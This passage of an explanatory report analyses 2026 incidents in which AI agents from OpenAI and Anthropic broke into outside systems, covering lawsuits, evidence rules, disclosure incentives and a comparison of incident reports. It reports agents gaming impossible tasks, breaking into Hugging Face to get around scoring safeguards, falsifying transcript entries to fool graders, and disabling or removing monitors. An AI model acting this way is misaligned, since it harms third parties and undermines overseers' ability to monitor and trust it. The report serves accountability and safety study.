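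LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. That wording fits an AI developer better than the federal Act's does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. According to Lotz, it argues both that the agents "knowingly" broke in and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. If true, that could show knowledge of a danger, but not necessarily that anyone knew the agents were entering Hugging Face.

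LASST may not have the right to sue. Under the anti-hacking law, only owners or lessees of the affected computers or data can bring private claims, so LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public about the break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss in a suit by a medical association. OpenAI can argue that LASST did not divert any resources because explaining AI dangers is its normal work.

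California's attorney general, by contrast, can sue without having suffered a loss. In its suit of 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It asks for court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

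If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. But a court could count each misleading statement, or each time someone received one. A California appeals court took a similar approach to deceptive marketing of surgical mesh in 2022 and upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI therefore risks larger penalties for its public statements than for the number of times its agents escaped.

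The state's second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on deception. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, so the state needs to show a danger well beyond Hugging Face.

On 12 November, after the incidents, non-profits filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and another developer to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The suit does not seek to punish a particular incident.

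If any of these cases reaches discovery, the companies will have to hand over relevant internal documents. A judge can keep much of that material confidential, so the other side may learn far more about an incident than the public does.

### How can a report become evidence against its author?

LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of its hacking tests. California's complaint cites the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the attorney general's office, the company's October report about agents disabling monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI defends itself by pointing to some of the same openness. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing detailed reports.

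A company can't usually keep its own report out of court as hearsay, because the rules of evidence let a party use its opponent's statements against it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what engineers knew at the time. A claimant needs these facts to prove carelessness or knowledge. For example, OpenAI's list of early warnings helps show that the company could have foreseen the break-in. Its statement that "in hindsight" some signals could have led it to respond sooner is less damaging, because the law judges a company by what was reasonable at the time.

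Reports by outsiders are harder to use as evidence. METR's findings are not OpenAI's statements, so a claimant might have to call their authors as witnesses or obtain the logs behind them.

The law protects repairs more than admissions. Under both federal and California rules, a claimant cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix anything. A claimant therefore could not use OpenAI's stricter isolation of its models after July to prove that its earlier isolation was careless. But if OpenAI claimed that nothing better had been feasible, the other side could use the improvement to contradict it. The rule often does not protect the investigation that led to the repair, because many courts treat finding out what happened as separate from fixing it. Some proposals would shield incident reports from use in court,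 but for now the ordinary rules apply.

### What does legal privilege protect?

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If an engineer emails a company lawyer to ask whether an agent's behaviour creates liability, the email is probably privileged. The other side can still ask the engineer under oath what the agent did and when the engineer noticed. The agent's transcripts and logs also remain available, because they existed before any lawyer became involved. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion does not make it privileged.

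A related rule protects work product, meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order the company to disclose factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. Lawyers' own analysis receives much stronger protection.

Two disputes over data breaches show how this can affect an incident investigation. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran two inquiries, an ordinary one into what had happened and another to help its lawyers. A court largely protected the second from disclosure. The bank Capital One hired a security firm through its lawyers after a breach in 2019, but the firm was already on retainer for similar work and the bank shared its report widely. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report, reasoning that the bank would have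 commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

An AI developer would have the same difficulty arguing that it wrote a root-cause analysis only for litigation, because it needs the analysis to decide whether training can safely restart. It could run a separate legal inquiry, as Target did, but its engineers might then lack the frankest account of what went wrong.

Publishing a report gives up any privilege in the report itself. A company that uses its lawyers' investigation to show that it behaved responsibly may also have to reveal more of it, since courts dislike selective disclosure. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter hold that sharing a privileged report with a regulator gives up the privilege against private claimants too. A company can reduce this risk by giving officials a factual account that leaves out its lawyers' advice.

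## How do the costs of disclosing compare with the costs of staying silent?

A candid incident report can help people who sue the company that wrote it, so a company that cares only about money will sometimes do better to stay silent. Whether it does depends mainly on how likely outsiders are to find out about the incident. The fines in current US law barely change the calculation, and the 2026 financial results are not detailed enough to show how much disclosure cost.

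### When does disclosure pay?

Suppose a company knows about an incident that nobody else has discovered. If it discloses the incident, it expects to lose an amount D through lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses a larger amount, L, because it has to answer for the concealment as well as the incident. If the probability of discovery is q, silence costs qL on average, so the company loses less by disclosing when q is greater than D/L.

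If D is $100 million and L is $400 million, both invented figures, disclosure pays when the chance of discovery is above 25%. A fine for failing to report adds to L, because the company pays it only if the failure is discovered. The table shows that most fines would change the threshold only slightly. Its last row applies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover to Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was about $4.6 billion according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

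| Fine added to L | Basis for the figure | Disclosure pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25% |
| $1 million | SB 53 maximum for one violation | 24.9% |
| $30 million | Proposed FRONTIER Act maximum for a report 30 days late | 23.3% |
| $138 million | EU maximum at Anthropic's 2025 revenue | 18.6% |

Even the EU fine would not persuade a company to disclose if it put its chance of being caught at one in ten. On these figures, the fine would have to be more than $600 million. The sums are also small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that rate, it takes in $100 million in about 13 hours and $1 million in about eight minutes.

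### What makes discovery likely?

An affected party with good logs can make discovery almost certain. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI could at most have hidden its own role. Hugging Face also greatly influenced how much the public learned. It published a 23-page technical report in late July, with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more later, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

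Researchers and employees matter more when the affected party notices nothing or can't tell who was responsible. Two outside researchers traced the edits on the German wiki, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks.

The risk of a leak also grows with time and with the number of secrets. If the chance of a leak is 5% each quarter, the cumulative chance passes 25% after a year and a half. A company with 53 unreported incidents, about the number that California's figures imply for OpenAI, has about a two in three chance that at least one will come out, even if each has only an independent 2% chance. Discovery of one would give investigators a reason to look for the rest.

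Anthropic published its cases in July, within a week of finding them. Two of the three organisations that its models entered had noticed nothing, so by this reasoning it might have been expected to keep quiet. Several things may have changed its calculation. It wanted to notify the organisations, and it could not control what they said afterwards. Its planned share sale had raised L. OpenAI had admitted to a larger incident nine days earlier, which probably lowered D for the next company to come forward. Anthropic may simply have thought disclosure was right, a motive that the cost model leaves out.

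Notification does not always lead to publicity, though, if California is right that OpenAI sent dozens of private notifications. An organisation may not want its customers to know that an agent got into its systems. Modal Labs, a technology company, faced this kind of publicity in July, when reports named it as another company whose systems OpenAI's agent had accessed. According to Forlini, Hugging Face then amended its report to clarify that the weakness was in something a Modal customer was running, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

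### Should silence give a company away?

In theory, outsiders can learn a lot from a company's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would gain by mentioning them. If he says there are at least six, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Because buyers assume the worst consistent with what they hear, the seller does best to tell them everything.

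Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer treats withheld data with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. If AI developers were in this position, those with minor incidents would report them to avoid suspicion of something worse, and the public could assume that any developer still silent was hiding a disaster.

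But this works only if outsiders know there is something to withhold. Grossman's seller knows how many apples he has, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding data back. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information that would move their company's share price. One answer is that investors do not know whether the managers have any news. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors also cannot tell whether a silent manager has no news or is hiding bad news, so managers disclose some news and withhold the rest.

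A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and that outsiders see a 50% chance that any given developer has had one. Suppose also that nobody discovers hidden incidents, but outsiders lower their valuation of a silent developer by the average loss they suspect. Developers would then disclose incidents that would cost them less than about $27 million and hide the rest.

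To see why, imagine 100 such developers. Fifty have had no incident, and about 37 are hiding one that would cost $63 million on average. Spread over all 87 silent developers, the hidden losses come to about $27 million each, so outsiders mark each of them down by that amount. A developer with a $20 million incident therefore does better to disclose it, while one with an $80 million incident does better to stay silent.

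In this example, developers disclose more when outsiders are more suspicious. If outsiders put the chance of an incident at 10%, developers would admit to losses of up to about $5 million. At 90% the limit would be about $63 million, and if outsiders were certain, developers would disclose everything, as Grossman and Milgrom predict. Before July 2026, few people outside the companies had reason to suspect that AI agents were breaking into strangers' computers. OpenAI's admission gave them a reason, which made silence less attractive for every other developer. Even so, the incidents that remain hidden in the example are always the worst ones.

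### Can a duty to report discourage looking?

A legal duty to disclose can leave companies with less to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Compulsory disclosure removes that choice, so the information is worth less to firms and fewer of them pay for it. Customers then learn everything firms know, but firms have gathered less information. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

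Making firms pay for the harm they cause does not necessarily solve the problem. If firms are liable only for negligence, those that take proper care pay nothing, so they still have the same reasons not to look for risks. Under strict liability, firms pay however careful they were. In the basic model, customers know they will be compensated, so they do not need to know the risk, and making disclosure compulsory changes nothing.

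An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to search old transcripts. In this example, the invented figures for D and L stay the same, there is a 20% chance that the transcripts contain an incident, and there is a 10% chance that outsiders would discover it. The search costs $5 million but lets the developer fix faults that would otherwise cost it $15 million.

- If the developer does not look, it expects to lose $8 million through discovery by outsiders.
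- If it looks and may keep quiet, it faces the same $8 million risk but gains $10 million from the search, so it ends up $2 million ahead.
- If it looks and must report, it expects to lose $20 million through disclosure and gains $10 million from the search, so it ends up $10 million behind.

The duty to report makes searching the worst of the three options, so the developer does not search its transcripts. If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering the incident, however, not searching would cost $24 million, and the developer would search despite the duty. This assumes that discovery costs the developer the same whether or not it knew about the incident. If not knowing lowers that cost, the developer has more reason not to search.

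Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure applies only partly to agent incidents. In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from good news, because firms that investigate more find more safe products to tell customers about. Agent incidents are bad news, and the person who most needs to hear about one is often a server owner who has never bought anything from the developer. A developer that investigates privately can still fix what it finds, but the server owner remains uninformed.

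Polinsky and Shavell also note that a duty to disclose would have no such drawback if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. Regulators rarely know enough to do that, but a law could at least require developers to keep their transcripts and search them regularly. In August, OpenAI asked California for a similar requirement, that developers monitor for serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives developers a reason not to look for incidents.

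### What happened to companies that hid cyberattacks?

Most evidence on concealment comes from cyberattacks on ordinary companies. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. Their earlier study covered 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing before outsiders exposed it. The other 86 attacks were immaterial.

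After adjusting for market movements, the researchers found that share prices fell by an average of 0.7% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.6% in the month after outsiders exposed a hidden one. With these figures as D and L, disclosing would cost less than staying silent at a 20% chance of discovery. But the companies had hidden the more serious attacks, so part of the larger fall probably reflected the attacks themselves. Among the few companies that published an estimate of the damage, the average was 1.8% of market value for hidden attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones.

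When the researchers compared attacks of similar severity on similar companies, share prices still fell about 1.2 percentage points more in the first few days after a hidden attack was exposed than after a company disclosed one. They then used the reporting law of each company's state of incorporation to adjust for unmeasured differences between companies that hide attacks and those that do not, and the gap disappeared. This is a weak test because state law only loosely predicted concealment, but the study does not establish that concealment itself costs shareholders anything.

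Companies incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches hid 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere, which suggests that reporting laws have some effect.

Announcing an attack before outsiders did also seemed to matter more than announcing it quickly. Companies that waited two weeks or more but then announced the attack themselves saw no larger fall in their share price than companies that announced it sooner. When outsiders exposed an attack that a company had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by 4.8% on average. These groups are small, with 20 and 30 cases. If the pattern is real, a company with no legal deadline can wait to see whether anyone notices without a larger fall in its share price, provided it announces the attack before outsiders do.

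Managers may also benefit personally from staying silent. Companies whose top executives held more stock and options than usual hid 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. Executives at an AI developer preparing to sell shares have a similar reason to avoid bad news.

The researchers estimated from the price movements that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance that the managers are hiding one. The figure could be as low as 20% under weaker assumptions. It measures investors' suspicion, as in Dye's theory, not q, the chance that outsiders will discover the truth.

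The study cannot include attacks that stayed hidden. Its companies also differ from AI developers, because a company that hackers have attacked can expect some sympathy, while a developer whose agents attacked someone else is the source of the harm. The developer's D is therefore probably higher, and its L may be too.

Share prices may also leave out much of the cost. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun finds that prices fall when a company discloses its first hack, and that the market reaction is short-lived but the attack affects the company's policies for up to five years.

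### What did disclosure cost in 2026?

Many of the visible costs at OpenAI came from the incidents rather than from disclosing them. The company paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini reports that it also deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. A careful company would have done much the same even if it had told no one. Disclosure also didn't cause the delay to Astra or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI's reasons concerned the models themselves.

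It is also unclear how many resources the companies moved from other work into security. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Without a comparable figure from before the incidents, we can't tell whether that share changed. In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much it spent.

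The lawsuits are better candidates for D, because LASST and California both quote OpenAI's own reports. But part of the cost of the lawsuits would also have arisen if someone else had exposed the break-in, as Hugging Face already had.

Investors showed little sign of alarm. In September, after two months of disclosures, Reuters reported that Anthropic might raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. In late October, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gave an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion. That is consistent with $2 trillion, so it does not show that the expected valuation had fallen. Public investors had not bought shares at either valuation.

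Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its break-ins, but more slowly than in the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% higher than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from almost 150% to 45%.

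According to thezvi, several things other than the disclosures could explain Anthropic's difficulties that quarter: customers disliked several of its models, its Fable model raised concerns about data retention, and demand may have been seasonally weak. He also thinks Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, which had the more serious incident. If customers had been punishing developers for break-ins, one would expect OpenAI to have struggled more, although the appeal of its new Astra model could have hidden such an effect.

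Disclosure could have cost Anthropic money even though the company kept growing. The cost is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned if it had kept quiet, and nobody can observe the second figure. One percentage point of growth in the third quarter was worth about $116 million, more than the invented D of $100 million. Anthropic could have lost that much because of its disclosures and still have reported growth of 45%.

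Some of the cost falls on competitors. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A developer that keeps its own incidents secret can therefore still lose business because of a rival's disclosure.

### Are incident reports a form of advertising?

D could even be negative. A report that a company's agents broke into a well-defended business is embarrassing, but it also shows customers that the model is very capable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to combining the two messages in July. Forlini quotes him telling reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one of them. This explanation for missing a break-in also promotes the models.

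Talk of agents escaping can also draw attention away from the people who ran them. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on developers or the users who instruct the agents, according to Free Press Journal.

OpenAI presents its detailed reports as a matter of transparency. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Both statements are too general to explain why a company disclosed a particular incident when it did.

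The incidents are better evidence, and they fit the advertising theory poorly. Anthropic gained no obvious commercial advantage by admitting to the visa applications or the false murder tip. The Hugging Face break-in was a much more impressive display of capability, but the victim announced it first. OpenAI also said in its later account that its staff had missed warnings, which does nothing to promote the product. The German wiki episode fits the theory better, since it was awkward without being impressive and OpenAI did not disclose it before the press did, but a wish to avoid embarrassment would explain that just as well.

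Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence for the theory too. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Some readers thought Anthropic was dramatising the power of its technology, but thezvi thought it was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Some evidence supports the suspicion that developers disclose incidents to obtain regulation that suits them. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident would exclude the edits to the German wiki, and Anthropic's draft bill would limit the Commerce Department's power to halt a model. Both companies had an interest in appearing candid while they made these proposals. But such reporting rules would do little to burden small competitors. Anthropic also warned investors about sweeping regulation, which is consistent with wanting to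 influence new rules once they seem likely, but much harder to reconcile with publishing incidents to bring them about.

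## What do the companies' own reports show, and what do they leave out?

Whatever a company's motive for publishing an incident report, readers can judge it by whether it covers dates, affected parties, cause, earlier warnings, staff decisions, repairs, corrections and outside checking. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review of how the agents had behaved. Together, the two documents describe the agents' actions in detail but explain much less about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, because OpenAI left that to a separate internal review and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine it.

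### Who wrote the two reports, and from what?

OpenAI worked from its own logs. It hired outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings and assist its lawyers, but it does not say which findings CrowdStrike confirmed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal prototype behind about 95% of the agents, because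 OpenAI had blocked access to it.

The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The reviewers would establish:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The review therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI responded well or badly.

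### Which period did the review cover?

The agreed period for the review was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers saw only one earlier transcript. Some accounts instead say the review covered 7 to 13 July, probably partly because Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, gives those dates as the period that OpenAI defined as in scope.

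OpenAI chose the start and end dates of the review period. The period began on the day agents first took administrator-level control of OpenAI's shared software and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It left out the warning signs in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed period, but the reviewers had almost no data from those days.

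### Where do the two reports disagree?

The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so the two documents are a partial check on each other. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Many could already produce the right answers, but believed that the software would reject answers they had reached by cheating. They broke into another company to get around this safeguard, which OpenAI was not using. If the reviewers are right, guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the motive.

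The two reports largely agree on the underlying cause. Agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not complete their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour increased during one of the prototype's training runs. The reviewers did not examine training, so OpenAI is the only source for these findings, though they are credible because they reflect badly on the company.

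The most important disagreement is about the agents' records. The reviewers found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. They describe all of these as small, obvious tests meant to fool the scoring software, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave the reviewers, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, which matters for the deception clause in California's reporting law.

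### What did staff know and decide?

Only OpenAI's report deals with this. Its narrative begins with a training run, but a table of events at the end lists agents writing the first file to the shared software on 20 April, 18 days before that run. The report does not explain why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or whether they knew what another team had seen in May.

OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can decide to pause work or notify affected parties. This suggests that some of these responsibilities were unclear in June, when a firm rule might have led staff to pause work after an alert.

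At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The reviewers think something outside the agents probably shut them down, but they don't know what. OpenAI's narrative of the break-in does not mention the stoppage. If a person stopped those runs, somebody at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before the alert of 19 July. If a crash or an automatic process stopped them, the attack shrank partly by luck.

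OpenAI also continued its containment work after its public announcement on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has tested this claim, and the review's terms excluded it. Even if the claim is correct, an alert might not have prevented the break-in. The alert of 27 June did not stop the evaluation, and staff were slow to act on another in September.

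### How independent was the review?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The company also commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The reviewers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

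The reviewers' wish to be invited back put a subtler pressure on them. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive findings. Admitting this influence makes those findings easier to trust, but their praise for OpenAI's openness deserves more caution.

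The review changed a great deal as it went on, which is the best evidence that it was more than a formality. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied transcripts that its staff had selected. By the second visit the reviewers had about 285, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The reviewers warned in their draft that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. To check the larger set, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and found the agents that had written 99 of them. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified entries only on this third visit, so a two-day review would have missed it.

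The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so they used the model to search and summarise them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The reviewers did not catch the model lying, but could not rule that out. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. This would not have required sending OpenAI's data elsewhere, since Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with a freely available model on its own machines.

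### How do the other companies' accounts compare?

The table applies the same list to the two August reports, Hugging Face's July accounts and Anthropic's July post about the break-ins at three organisations.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | From 20 April, many to the minute | Approximate times, almost all from 7–13 July | To the minute, 9–13 July | Exact for detection; only the month for the earliest case |
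| Affected parties | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal, an unnamed "Organization 1" | Extent of harm out of scope | Itself and the owners of five customer datasets | Three organisations, one not yet reached |
| Cause | Impossible tasks, persistent models, flawed training rewards | Impossible tasks and contact between agents; training out of scope | Weaknesses in its data processing | Unintended internet access; instructions describing a simulation |
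| Earlier warnings | May, 27 June and 5 July | One transcript from before 7 July | Timeline starts on 9 July | Admits it could have checked records more thoroughly |
| Decisions by staff | Some decisions, few reasons | Out of scope | Little detail | Misunderstanding with its testing partner |
| Repairs | Detailed, some still planned | Out of scope | Listed in its first notice | Halted cyber evaluations; more detail on 31 August |
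| Corrections | Expanded its account in stages | Revised its drafts as data arrived | Clarified Modal's role | Fourth case public by 10 September |
| Outside checking | CrowdStrike on unspecified findings; METR and Redwood on conduct | OpenAI could comment and redact | Forensic specialists; OpenAI contributed | METR review planned |

Hugging Face's account is valuable because it rests on evidence that OpenAI did not control. Its timeline of 27 July has four named authors and more than 130 other signatories, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that the investigators recovered the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used, then matched them with Hugging Face's own records. The timeline covers only the actions the investigators could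 recover. It also begins on 9 July, so it leaves out the unauthorised project that OpenAI's agents had created on the site in May.

Hugging Face reported in its first notice that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, and that the company had since improved its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its weekend response may therefore have been slow, but the notice does not give the time of the first alert.

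In the notice, the company was careful about what it did not yet know, including whether the intruder had reached customer data. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice and attributes later changes in the account to new evidence. He also warns against reading too much into statements about what investigators did not find. Some data may have left the system even if the logs they reviewed show no bulk copying. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models trying to evade human oversight.

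OpenAI released its account more gradually. Between its July posts and its August report, it gave a last-minute talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the talk to assemble a chronology. The talk described message boards that agents had used in training since May. Publishing in stages is reasonable while an investigation continues, but readers can't reliably judge from the first announcement how much warning a company had.

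Anthropic's July post describes the cause and scale of the incidents well. It reports how many runs the company searched and how many incidents it found, so readers can work out how rare they were. The company's October disclosure about the visa applications was less informative. It omitted the number of applications, which the State Department supplied.

Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents, but in the search of public documents described below, METR found no case from either company with enough detail to include. Both took part in METR's risk assessment in the spring, so they were willing to share some information privately.

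### Why do companies withhold details?

During the review, OpenAI most often cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting disclosure. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although the reviewers' private report had contained more than 100. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the prototype. Such details could help competitors, but they could also help people understand why the agents behaved as they did.

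Companies also withhold names to protect affected parties. OpenAI refers to one platform only as "Organization 1", and the reviewers left out search terms that would have identified services not yet publicly linked to the incident. An affected organisation may well want anonymity, but its users then can't tell whether they should check their own accounts.

Security is a good reason to delay disclosure while a flaw is unfixed. OpenAI reported the flaws in its shared software to the supplier, JFrog, and worked with it on fixes. The case for secrecy weakens once a fix is available. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually published extensive technical detail.

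None of these reasons explains why OpenAI wrote so little about its staff's decisions. The company could explain why responders let an evaluation continue, and doing so would not expose a password, a victim or a training method. Its stated reason is that it is still reviewing its processes. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of the companies' models, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR adds new cases as it finds them.

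METR's count of 44 cases does not measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes about individual incidents, so it would be unfair to conclude that its models behave worst. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases. Many of the 44 had no effect outside a test, so the count cannot be compared with the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI.

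METR graded each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the developer had applied it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models, but in October an OpenAI coding agent removed its own monitor.

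After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for systematic, independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents, as The Decoder reported. The August review met only part of that standard. It left out three questions METR had wanted such investigations to cover: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates, supplied the data and could redact the result. An investigator with legal powers would not need the company's agreement on any of these.

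## What have official inquiries added to the companies' own reports?

By early December 2026, official inquiries had obtained OpenAI's explanation of why it was late to tell Australia about a break-in at a government health portal, and its admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No inquiry had publicly established what OpenAI's managers knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

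| Inquiry | Opened | Legal power | What it sought | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian parliament's committee on AI | Already under way; questioned OpenAI on 6 October | Can ordinarily summon witnesses and documents | Why OpenAI gave notice so late | Testimony and an apology |
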